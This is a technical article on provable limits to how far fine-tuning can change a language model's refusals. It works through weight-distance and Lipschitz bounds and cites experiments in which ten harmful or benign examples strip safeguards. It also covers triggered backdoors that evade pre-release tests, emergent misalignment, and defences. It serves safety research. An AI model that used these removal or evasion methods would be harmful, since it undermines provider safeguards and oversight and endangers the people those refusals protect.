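# Provable limits on how far restricted fine-tuning can change a model's safety behaviour

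## What a fine-tuning budget limits, and what a bound would have to prove

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished AI model on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to one task. Several companies sell it as a service. A customer uploads a file of examples, the company trains a copy of its language model on them, and the customer sends requests to the copy. The company has normally trained the original model to refuse dangerous requests, and it evaluates the original before release. Customers then deploy many copies, each with its own weights and possibly its own behaviour.

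Providers rarely repeat the safety training on every copy. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons: repeating it would take too much computation for each request, and it might spoil the customization the customer wanted. On its Azure platform, Microsoft automatically scans the training file and then tests the tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. But a test result holds only for the prompts tested, and users will send others.

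A proof could in principle do better. The provider would set a fine-tuning budget, which here means any limit it can enforce on a job, such as training steps, learning rate, number of examples or distance from the original weights. It would then compute a certificate once, before any customer had trained anything. A certificate is a bound with a proof that it holds for every model in a stated set. Here the set is every model that a job within the budget could produce, and the bound might be that none of them answers more than 2% of a given list of harmful requests.

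### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token, appends it and repeats. The weights therefore determine a probability distribution over whole responses to each prompt. The symbol θ0 stands for the original model's weights, after the provider's safety training and before the customer's fine-tuning.

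In supervised fine-tuning each example pairs a prompt with the response that the customer wants. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the job as a search for the weight change Δθ that minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(a_i \mid s_i,u_i;\ \theta_0+\Delta\theta),$$

where $s_i$ is the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), $u_i$ the user's message and $a_i$ the wanted response. Training software computes the gradient of this sum, the direction in weight space in which it rises fastest, and takes a small step the other way. The learning rate scales the step. One step usually draws on a batch of several examples, and one full pass through the file is an epoch.

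Refusal training is the same operation with different data. The provider fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and often adds reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers guide the training. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) note in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* that the provider has to finish this stage without seeing the customer's data or knowing how much of it will be harmful. The customer's fine-tuning job then adjusts the same weights, and the formula above does not reward keeping the refusals.

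Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is cheaper. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W = W_0 + s\,BA.$$

A $W_0$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. With rank 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, so the job trains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. The factor $s$ comes from a setting that most services call alpha. IBM's *Parameters for tuning foundation models* defines alpha as a multiplier on the adapter's changes before they are added to the base weights, so a customer who doubles alpha doubles the weight change a given adapter produces.

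### The limits that services already set

The fine-tuning settings that providers offer in 2026 mostly control how long and how fast a model trains. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* lists three for supervised jobs: epochs, batch size and a learning-rate multiplier. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* lists the same three for Azure. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists epochs, a learning-rate multiplier and an adapter size, which determines how many parameters the job trains. Together AI, which hosts open models, also lets customers set the LoRA rank and alpha and a cap on the size of the gradient, as documented in *Create job*.

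Some services publish numerical ranges. AWS's *Custom model hyperparameters* gives them for the models on Amazon Bedrock, its model-hosting service, and Qwen Cloud gives them for its own platform.

| Service | Default learning rate | Permitted learning rate | Permitted epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Amazon Nova models | 0.00001 | 0.000001 to 0.0001 | 1 to 5 |
| AWS, Meta Llama 3.1 | 0.0001 | 0.000005 to 0.1 | 1 to 10 |
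| Qwen Cloud | 0.0001 | anything above 0 | 1 to 200 |

A certificate has to use the maximum learning rate and number of epochs, because a customer may choose them. For Nova, which defaults to 2 epochs, the product of learning rate and epochs at these maximums works out to 25 times the default on the same data. For Llama 3.1, which defaults to 5 epochs, it works out to 2,000 times the default.

None of these settings caps the distance between the tuned and original models, in weights or in outputs. The closest is beta, a setting in OpenAI's version of direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. A higher beta increases the penalty for departing from a reference model, but a strong enough training signal from the data can still outweigh that penalty.

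OpenAI is also ending its fine-tuning service, at least the self-serve version. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it closed the service to organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from its remaining active customers on 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

### Three links from budget to harm

A proof that starts from a limit on training and ends at a limit on harmful answers has to pass through two intermediate quantities:

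$$\text{budget}\ \Rightarrow\ \|\theta-\theta_0\|\le R\ \Rightarrow\ D(p_\theta,\,p_{\theta_0})\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ P_\theta(\text{harmful response})\le h.$$

θ stands for the fine-tuned weights, and $\|\theta-\theta_0\|$ is the weight distance, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all weights. $D$ is some measure of how far apart the two models' response distributions are. Some methods start partway through the chain. For example, a provider that restricts the model's outputs directly does not need the first two links.

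The first link, from budget to weight distance, is mostly simple accounting, but it fails if the budget leaves out a relevant quantity. A limit on epochs limits the number of steps only if the provider also limits the number of examples and fixes the batch size. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google Cloud has accepted files of up to 10 million text examples. A limit on each job also doesn't limit a customer's total training if the customer can run jobs in sequence. Together AI lets a customer continue from the checkpoint of an earlier job, and Google Cloud supports the same thing as "continuous tuning". If each job can move the weights by $R$, then $k$ jobs in a row can move them by up to $kR$. Together AI's customers may also start from a model on Hugging Face, a public repository of models, so the starting point need not be the θ0 that anyone evaluated.

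Limiting an adapter's rank does not by itself limit how far fine-tuning can move the weights, because a rank-one matrix can be arbitrarily large. Bounding that distance also requires limits on the entries of $A$ and $B$ and on alpha.

Most of the mathematical difficulty lies in the second link, from weight distance to output distribution. A proof needs something like a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in weights over the region in question. A change in an early layer alters the input to every later one, so a crude estimate multiplies the layers' constants together, and in a model with many layers the product quickly becomes enormous. The true constant may be far smaller, but proving that is hard, and measuring the ratio on a few sample updates gives no guarantee about other updates.

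The usual measure of output change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt $x$ and possible responses $y$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta_0})=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence between two models is the log-ratio of the probabilities they give a response, averaged over responses drawn from the model named first. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The order of the models matters. Suppose the original model complies with a certain harmful request 1% of the time and the tuned model 50% of the time, and we record only whether each model complies or refuses. The divergence is then about 1.61 nats with the tuned model first and 0.64 nats with the original first. Divergence also adds up over a response, so an average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 3 nats over 300 tokens.

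The third link turns a limit on divergence into a limit on the probability of harm. The result depends on which divergence the proof limits and on how often the original model already answered harmfully. The link can fail if the divergence limit doesn't cover harmful requests. A provider may know that the two models agree closely on ordinary traffic, but that traffic contains few harmful requests, so the models may still differ on those. The link also needs a definition of harm. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 prohibited categories, and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5. This is one version of a harmful-response rate, the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully according to a stated judge. Responses that scored 4 do not count, so a certificate that limits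 this rate would not limit how many responses score 4.

### From steps and learning rate to weight distance

For plain gradient descent the first link takes two lines. Step $t$ changes the weights by $-\eta g_t$, where η is the learning rate and $g_t$ the gradient. Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient longer than $c$ to length $c$, so no step is longer than $\eta c$. By the triangle inequality, $T$ steps cover at most the sum of their lengths:

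$$\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta\,\|g_t\|\ \le\ \eta c T.$$

The limit holds for any training data, including data an attacker designed. With η = 0.00001 and $c$ = 1, which are Together AI's defaults, and $T$ = 100 steps, it works out to 0.001. A hundred steps is one pass through 3,200 examples in batches of 32. But the customer can turn clipping off by setting the clipping value to 0, which removes the limit.

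Fine-tuning seldom uses plain gradient descent, though. Qi and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with AdamW, a variant of an optimizer called Adam. For every weight separately, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and a running average of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If all the gradients shrink tenfold, so do both parts of the fraction, and the step stays the same. Each weight therefore moves by about η per step however small its gradient, and clipping no longer limits the distance. With $d$ weights, one step has length about $\eta\sqrt d$, and $T$ steps in a constant direction reach

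$$\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|\ \approx\ \eta T\sqrt d.$$

For a model with $d$ = 7.6 billion parameters, roughly the size of the open model Qwen2.5-7B, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 87,000. The same learning rate and hundred steps now allow a weight distance of about 0.001 × 87,000 = 87, instead of 0.001.

The figure of 87 is approximate, and a proof would need a strict limit. A weight whose gradient suddenly grows can move by more than η in one step, because the average of squares responds more slowly than the average of gradients. At Adam's usual settings (decay factors of 0.9 and 0.999), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the excess to a factor of about 2.2 within the first hundred steps, so a strict limit for this example is just under 200. AdamW's weight decay, if the customer switches it on, also pulls the weights towards zero. Most jobs will move the weights less than 87. If every weight moved by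 exactly η each step but with an independent random sign, the expected distance would be near 8.7 (87/√100).

How the weight distance is spread across the weights also matters. In the Adam example, no single weight moves by much more than 0.001, and the distance is 87 because there are 7.6 billion weights. A method that uses a limit on each weight's change can start from about 0.001, but it must still account for all those small changes at once.

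The calculation is different for LoRA. $B$ normally starts at zero and $A$ at small random values, and the change in one matrix has size at most $s\|B\|\|A\|$, where $s$ is a scaling factor set by the rank and alpha. Over $T$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, Adam moves each entry of $B$ and $A$ by at most roughly $\eta T$ from its initial value. The provider can therefore compute a limit from the rank, alpha, number of steps, learning rate and initial values.

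A provider with the tuned weights on its own machines can also skip the derivation by measuring the distance after training, then rejecting a model that has moved too far or scaling the change back until it fits within $R$. This makes the first link the easy one, but a larger $R$ means the second link needs a smaller Lipschitz constant. To keep a log-probability within 1 nat of its original value, the constant must be below 1,000 when $R$ is 0.001, and below about 0.0115 when $R$ is 87 (arithmetic).

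### What a bound may cover

A bound on the effect of a weight change of size $R$ may apply to a random change or to the worst possible one, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose an output depends on a single direction in weight space, with slope 1. The worst change of length 87 shifts that output by 87. A random change of the same length shifts it by about 0.001, because typically only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length lies along that direction, where $d$ is the number of weights. Fine-tuning on harmful examples follows the gradient, which to first order points in the direction that most quickly raises the probability of those harmful answers, so the resulting change is not random in this sense.

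Results also differ in the prompts they cover. A bound for one prompt is the easiest to compute, and a provider can repeat the calculation for each prompt in a fixed test set. Extending the bound to a distribution of prompts requires statistical inference from a random sample of that distribution. If a model gave no harmful answers to 330 randomly drawn prompts, the true rate of harmful answers would be below about 0.9% with 95% confidence. With ten prompts, the number Akram and colleagues used in their experiment, the limit would be about 26% by the same calculation. The prompts in a hand-written benchmark are not a random sample of what users send, so even the 0.9% limit would not carry over to deployment. Sampling also gives no guarantee against a hostile user who searches for a prompt that works.

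A small limit on the average change in a model's behaviour can still allow a large change on rare requests. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a model that stops refusing altogether raises the harmful share of all its answers by at most 0.0001. A certificate that limits the average change to 0.001 would permit this. The provider wants a bound on how much the model's behaviour changes on the dangerous requests themselves.

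A bound also depends on what it assumes about the customer. Huang and colleagues distinguish people who upload harmful examples by accident, which they consider more common, from people who do it on purpose. A bound that assumes ordinary data, or gradients of typical size, may work for the first group but gives no guarantee against the second. Deliberate attackers need little data; Qi and colleagues, for example, removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with 10 examples. The survey's threat model assumes that the customer controls the data and the provider controls the training settings. But the services above let customers choose some of those settings, so the proof has to use the maximum values that the provider enforces.

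A bound is sound if nothing in its stated set violates it. Suppose a provider fine-tunes 50 copies of a model, finds a harmful-response rate of at most 2% in each, and announces 2% as the limit. That figure may be a good forecast, but it is not a sound bound, because a fifty-first copy could exceed it. A sound bound is vacuous if it excludes nothing of interest. For example, a limit of 100% on the harmful-response rate is vacuous because every model satisfies it. A proof that fine-tuning multiplies the probability of a harmful answer by at most a million is also vacuous if the original probability was one in a thousand, because the resulting limit is greater than 1.

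A sound, informative certificate can still be useless to a provider if the budget it covers is too small. A certificate valid up to a weight distance of 0.01 would cover the gradient-descent job described above ten times over. The limit for the Adam job, with the same learning rate and number of steps, is 8,700 times larger.

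## How much safety behaviour has changed under very small fine-tunes

Experiments cannot prove a limit on what fine-tuning does to a model, but a single one can refute a proposed limit. Let $H(B)$ be the highest harmful-response rate that any job within budget $B$ can produce from a given original model. A sound certificate for $B$ cannot state a limit below $H(B)$, and $H(B)$ is at least the rate $h(r)$ that researchers observe after any one job $r$ within the budget:

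$$\text{certified limit}\ \ge\ H(B)\ \ge\ h(r).$$

If one permitted fine-tuning job leaves a model answering half of the harmful requests on a list, no correct proof can show that every job within the same budget keeps that rate to 2% or less. The same is true for any larger budget, since it also permits that job. This limit doesn't apply to other models or lists, and a provider can avoid it by tightening the budget enough to exclude the job.

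### Ten examples and five steps

The best-known lower bounds date from 2023 and concern models that are long outdated. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model, on their own machines. Each run lasted 5 epochs and used 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. The rates below are shares of their 330 harmful test requests.

| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
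|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on ten examples, with a batch size of ten, took five steps, one per epoch.

The Llama 2 job also gives a rough floor on the harmful-response rate that a certificate based on weight distance must allow. Qi and colleagues trained all the weights with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00005. The model has about 6.7 billion weights ($d$), so $\sqrt d$ is about 82,000, and five steps can move the weights a distance of about 0.00005 × 5 × 82,000, or 20. This calculation ignores weight decay. Adam's steps can exceed the learning rate by only about 1% in so short a job, so 20 is close to a strict limit. A sound certificate for every model within that distance of Llama-2-7b-Chat would therefore have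 to allow a harmful-response rate of at least 50% on this list. The job may have moved the weights much less than 20, in which case the same floor also applies to a smaller region.

The training file need not contain anything harmful. Qi and colleagues wrote a second set of ten examples with no harmful content, and none of the moderation tools they tried flagged it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 87.3% after 10 epochs. Llama 2's rose from 0% to 72.1% after 5 epochs but was 68.2% after 10, so longer training can make a model slightly less harmful. A certificate for a cap of 10 epochs still has to allow 72.1%, because a customer can stop at 5.

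Those ten examples were an attack, but customers with no bad intentions can weaken refusals as well. One epoch on Alpaca, a public set of about 50,000 ordinary instructions with answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. (GPT-3.5 Turbo starts higher here than in the table because the system prompt was different.)

### Ordinary data on newer models

More recent work shows how much the outcome depends on which ordinary examples a customer happens to use. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used seven scoring methods to rank the examples in Dolly, another public set of ordinary instructions, by how much each seemed likely to damage safety. From each ranking they drew five subsets of 1,000 examples, from the riskiest to the safest, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. This made 35 jobs per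 model, all using LoRA with rank 8 and 10 epochs. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the responses.

| Original model | Lowest harmful-response rate in 35 jobs | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% | 84.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.7% | 79.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 45.3% |

A provider that limits the number of examples and epochs, the rank and the learning rate cannot tell these jobs apart. A certificate has to cover the worst of them, so for Qwen3-8B with this budget it would have to allow at least 84.2%, even if most customers' models end up far below that. An attacker could also use such a ranking to pick examples with harmful effects from a file that any content filter would pass.

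Larger models in the same family did somewhat better. Wang and colleagues ranked examples with Qwen3-8B, then fine-tuned the larger models on the riskiest subset. The rate was 55.1% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 28.9% for the 32-billion-parameter one. Both are still much smaller than the models leading companies sell, and the trend may not continue.

The damage also doesn't build up evenly. In one run on 5,000 Dolly examples, Wang and colleagues tracked how far Qwen3-8B's weights had moved along a direction that they had obtained by fine-tuning on harmful data. Over the first 6 units of movement, a safety score from a separate reward model fell only from about 5 to 4. It then dropped below 1, although the movement had slowed down. A provider who measured the slope early in the run and extrapolated would have badly underestimated the loss. This is one practical reason why a Lipschitz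 bound has to use the steepest slope anywhere in the region. (Geometric theories of safety loss offer an explanation of why ordinary data moves weights this way at all.)

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) found a similar spread between tasks. They gave the base version of Llama 2 7B their own safety training and then fine-tuned it for 3 epochs on one task at a time. The average harmful-response rate over three lists was 66.0% after 5,000 maths problems, 46.4% after 10,000 coding tasks and 6.2% after 5,000 film-review sentences. Their safety training used only 10,000 examples and no reinforcement learning. I expect commercial safety training to hold up better, so this is weaker evidence about the models that providers offer.

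### Narrow training and rank-one adapters

All of these experiments count harmful answers to harmful requests. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the training data, an effect that Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 samples of code with security flaws, then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

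Later the same year, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a single adapter of rank one, the lowest possible rank. A cap on rank therefore can't rule out the effect. A certificate for a list of harmful requests wouldn't rule it out either, because the certificate could be correct even if the model's answers to other questions had changed.

### Defences meant to raise the cost

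If five steps can undo a model's refusals, a provider might try to harden the original model so that an attacker needs many more. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen such defences. Some train the model to keep refusing under limited changes to its weights or internal activations. Others simulate a short attack during safety training and penalise its success, or try to erase the internal features that harmful answers rely on. A few arrange the weights so that learning to give harmful answers damages the model's general ability.

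The team tested six of the fifteen defences on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs (3,375 steps) at each of three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. They measured general ability and harmfulness at 21 points in each run. Harmfulness was the average StrongREJECT score, which rates from 0 to 1 how useful a response is for a harmful request, so it isn't comparable with the percentages above.

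Harmfulness was higher at the end than at the start in all 72 runs. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. For Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made practically no difference by the end. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

One combination did resist the attack, with a defence called VAA keeping Zephyr-7B's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout. But before the attack, the defended model scored 0.425 on general ability, against 0.664 for the undefended one. In a few other runs harmfulness rose but general ability fell, which would leave an attacker with a less useful model. With VAA on Qwen3-8B, for instance, harmfulness ended at 0.241 while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. Each run used a single random seed and the same attack data. Training also stopped after three epochs,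 so Zephyr's resistance might have given way later.

Zloczower and colleagues were considering released weights, where nobody can stop an attacker from training for longer. A fine-tuning service can stop a job at 100 steps, so a defence that only delays the damage could be useful there. But in most runs harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. The study's early measurements don't show how much a defence would help under a provider's step cap, because they fall in the warm-up phase of a much longer learning-rate schedule. That would need to be measured at the cap, with a schedule that fits it.

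Another approach is to simulate longer attacks during safety training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) does this with PATCHER, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total weight change, δ. It then trains the model for 1,000 steps to give safe responses both at its current weights θ and at θ + δ, and repeats the cycle 15 times. Most earlier methods compute a new attack for every step. Reusing one δ for 1,000 steps takes less compute, which makes long simulated attacks practical.

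The researchers attacked the resulting models with 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. The table shows harmful-response rates on AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests.

| Model | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.2% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.7% | 56.4% |

The defence helped every model, but the largest still answered more than half of the requests. The size of the benefit also depends heavily on the judge. With Qwen3-Max, the judge used for the table, the smallest model's average rate over three lists was about 51% with ordinary safety training and about 21% with PATCHER. When the researchers rescored the responses with four other judges, the gap shrank to between 3 and 6 points (one judge gave 21.6% and 16.9%). PATCHER's own results had a standard deviation of 2.5 to 4.7 points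 between random seeds. PATCHER still did better with every judge, but the 30-point advantage is not solid. The researchers also found attacks that worked better against PATCHER. A different optimizer raised its overall rate to 44.9%, and a LoRA attack with a higher learning rate raised it above 60%.

The paper contains two proved propositions, which a hurried reader could take for a certificate. The first concerns σ, the relative error in the gradient that the defence follows during training, compared with the gradient that would best prepare the model for the real attack. For a small learning rate η,

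$$\sigma\ \le\ \eta\,a\,N\;+\;\eta\,b\,G\,(N-n)\quad\text{up to terms of order }\eta^2.$$

Here $n$ and $N$ are the numbers of steps in the simulated and real attacks. The constants $a$ and $b$ limit how quickly the gradients of the attacker's and defender's losses can change, and $G$ limits the ratio of their sizes. A longer simulated attack shrinks the second term, which supports the design. The second proposition shows that reusing δ adds only a small further error. Both propositions assume plain gradient descent and a simulated attack that uses the real attacker's data. The propositions limit only an error in the defender's training signal, and even a defender with a perfect signal might end up with a model that gives harmful answers after the attack.

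### Why surviving attacks proves no minimum cost

Let $C$ be the smallest number of fine-tuning steps in which any attack could raise a given model's harmful-response rate to 50%. Every successful attack puts an upper limit on $C$, which is at most five for Llama-2-7b-Chat. A failed attack doesn't give a lower limit, because a different attack with the same number of steps might have succeeded. To establish that $C$ is above 100, a provider must show that no possible job of up to 100 steps reaches the 50% rate, and failed attacks alone can't show this.

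In practice, small changes to an attack have often changed whether a defence appeared to work. Zloczower and colleagues describe an earlier retest of two defences, RepNoise and TAR, in which changes to the random seed, the training software or the data overturned the original conclusions. Alssum and colleagues tested a method that penalises the tuned model whenever its internal activations on the customer's data depart from the original model's. When 10% of the maths data was harmful, the harmful-response rate was 2.7% with this method, against 76.7% with standard fine-tuning. The method's rate rose to 55.6% when 20% of the data was harmful.

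Another method in the same study held up much better. It mixes a few hundred safety examples into the customer's job and trains the model to reproduce its original outputs on them. Its rate was still only 4.8% when 30% of the data was harmful. A service can enforce this method because it runs the training itself. Enforcing it changes which jobs are permitted, so the floors from plain fine-tuning no longer directly apply. The 4.8% is a new floor for these jobs, and the ceiling is still unknown.

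Testing each tuned model before release can miss harmful behaviour that appears only with a trigger. Qi and colleagues produced a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that answered 4.2% of their test requests harmfully, close to the original model's 1.8%. When they added a short trigger phrase to each request, the rate rose to 63.3%. A provider that tested only the requests without the trigger would probably have approved the model.

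### Compute as a budget

Compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training job, looks attractive as a budget because it combines model size, examples and epochs in a single number that a provider can meter. A common estimate is 6 operations per weight per training token. Ten examples, assumed to be 500 tokens each, come to 25,000 tokens over 5 epochs, so fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on them takes about 10<sup>15</sup> operations. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, which by the same estimate took about 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations for the 7-billion-parameter version. The ten-example fine-tune that took this model's harmful-response rate to 50% therefore needed roughly one eighty-millionth of the compute used in its original training.

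More compute doesn't reliably cause more damage either. The Alpaca job processed about a thousand times as many examples as the ten-example job, counting repeats, but left Llama 2 at 16.1%, compared with 50.0% after the ten-example job. All 35 jobs in Wang and colleagues' experiment used the same number of examples and epochs, yet the results for Qwen3-8B ranged from 1.1% to 84.2%. A provider could in principle cap compute low enough to rule out the ten-example attack, but that would also rule out almost all useful customization.

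European regulation does use compute to classify modified models. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose AI model normally becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 2 7B a third would be about 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, some 27 million times the ten-example job. (The model itself falls slightly short of the 10<sup>23</sup> operations that the guidelines use to identify general-purpose models, so the comparison only illustrates the scale.)

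The Commission uses that threshold to decide who takes on a provider's legal duties, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. A modifier's duties cover only the modification. The Commission wanted a test that identifies modifications likely to change a model's capabilities or risks significantly. It never claims in the guidelines that a model modified below the threshold keeps its refusals, so it would be unfair to read the threshold as a failed safety bound.

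## Lipschitz bounds: from matrix norms to a verified ball around GPT-2

The experiments above give a lower bound on the harm that a sound certificate must allow. An upper bound requires a proof. The most direct proofs follow a weight change through the network layer by layer, bounding how much each layer can amplify it. They provide the second link in the chain by using weight distance to bound the change in output.

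### Following a weight change through the layers

The standard bound of this kind comes from work on why large networks do well on new data. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro proved it in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) for a plain stack of $K$ layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_i$, and between layers ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The stack has no attention or other parts specific to transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

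The proof uses the spectral norm $\|W\|$, the largest factor by which the matrix $W$ can lengthen a vector. Suppose fine-tuning changes each $W_i$ to $W_i+U_i$. Write $x_i$ for the original network's output at layer $i$, and $\Delta_i$ for its distance from the tuned network's output there. The difference at the next layer has two causes: the new matrix amplifies the difference that already exists, and the change $U_{i+1}$ acts on the original signal. ReLU never lengthens a vector or moves two vectors further apart, so

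$$\Delta_{i+1}\ \le\ \big(\|W_{i+1}\|+\|U_{i+1}\|\big)\,\Delta_i\;+\;\|U_{i+1}\|\,\|x_i\|.$$

If inputs have length at most $B$, then $x_i$ has length at most $B$ times the product of the first $i$ spectral norms. The lemma also has a condition on the size of the change: $\|U_i\|\le\|W_i\|/K$ in every layer. Each layer then amplifies an existing difference by at most $\|W_i\|(1+1/K)$, and $K$ factors of $1+1/K$ multiply to less than $e$, about 2.72. Applying the inequality $K$ times gives

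$$\|f_{\theta}(x)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\|\ \le\ e\,B\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{K}\|W_i\|\Big)\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\|U_i\|}{\|W_i\|}.$$

The sum grows slowly with depth, but the product can grow exponentially. For example, fine-tuning a 32-layer network with inputs of length 1 might change every matrix by 0.1% of its norm, well within the permitted 1/32. The sum is then 0.032. The output can change by at most 0.087 if every matrix has spectral norm 1, but that limit rises to about 3.7 × 10<sup>8</sup> if every matrix has norm 2, because the product is then 2<sup>32</sup>, or 4.3 billion. Rescaling the matrices doesn't help, because halving one and doubling another leaves both the network's output and the product unchanged.

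The second limit is enormous because the product is how much a signal would grow if every layer stretched it as much as possible. This would require each layer's output to point exactly in the direction that the next layer stretches most, and ReLU to leave that output unchanged. Signals in a trained network may be stretched far less, but the lemma uses only the norms, so it has to cover the worst case.

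Even the favourable case gives only a weak guarantee for a language model. If the outputs were scores for possible next tokens, a change of 0.087 could alter each token's log-probability by up to about 0.17 nats, or its probability by a factor of 1.19. Over a 300-token answer, these limits add up to 52 nats, which is far too loose to limit the total probability of harmful answers.

### From training settings to matrix norms

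To apply the lemma, the provider has to derive a limit on each $\|U_i\|$ from the budget. In the earlier Adam job, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and 100 steps, each weight moves by about 0.001. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the spectral norm of the change is about 0.13 if the signs are random and about 4.1 if they are all the same. A proof that covers arbitrary training data has to use 4.1. With 32 layers, the lemma's condition then holds only if each original matrix has norm 131 or more, and the product of 32 such norms is about 10<sup>68</sup>.

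For LoRA the limit is $\|U\|\le s\|B\|\|A\|$. With rank 8, a learning rate of 0.0001 and again 100 steps, each of the 32,768 entries of $B$ moves by at most about 0.01. Since $B$ starts at zero, this limits $\|B\|$ to 1.8. If $\|A\|$ starts at 0.6, the same calculation limits its final value to 2.4. With $s=2$, the limit on $\|U\|$ is about 8.7. A provider that measures the adapter after training can instead use the actual norm of $BA$, which takes little computation because $B$ and $A$ are thin.

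As noted earlier, a cap on rank gives no such limit. It even works against the provider when weight distance is the budget, because a low-rank change can stretch some signal much further than an evenly spread change at the same distance. A change of rank $r$ whose entries have total Euclidean length $F$ has spectral norm at least $F/\sqrt r$, which for rank 8 is at least 35% of $F$. A change spread evenly over all 4,096 directions has a spectral norm of only $F/64$, or 1.6% of $F$.

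### Limits on each weight and the margin between two answers

Other certificates guarantee that a network's prediction stays the same as long as no weight changes by more than a set limit. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) describes one that Weng and colleagues published in 2020. It needs an extra optimization routine. Developers can also use it in training together with interval bounds, which a later method applies to whole regions of weight space.

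Tsai and colleagues derived a simpler formula for feed-forward classifiers with ReLU or similar functions. Their property is a margin, the score of one class minus the score of another. A refusal has the same form if one takes the score of a token that begins a refusal and subtracts the score of a token that begins compliance. Suppose every weight in layer $n$ moves by at most $\epsilon$ and the other layers stay fixed. Each entry of that layer's output then moves by at most $\epsilon\|z_{n-1}\|_1$, where $z_{n-1}$ is the layer's input and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values. Later layers can amplify the change by their largest row sum of absolute values, $R_k$. For classes $i$ and $j$, with $w_i$ and $w_j$ their rows in the last matrix, the margin moves by at most

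$$\epsilon\,\|w_i-w_j\|_1\,\|z_{n-1}\|_1\prod_{k=n+1}^{K-1}R_k.$$

The largest $\epsilon$ the theorem permits is the original margin divided by everything that multiplies $\epsilon$ in the bound, so it differs between inputs and networks. Using the actual input $z_{n-1}$ makes the formula tighter than one based on norms alone, but it still includes a product over later layers. A row of 4,096 weights of typical size 0.01 has an absolute sum of about 41, and multiplying that sum across thirty layers gives about 10<sup>48</sup>. Tsai and colleagues also extended the result to simultaneous changes in several layers and designed a training loss to keep the bounds small.

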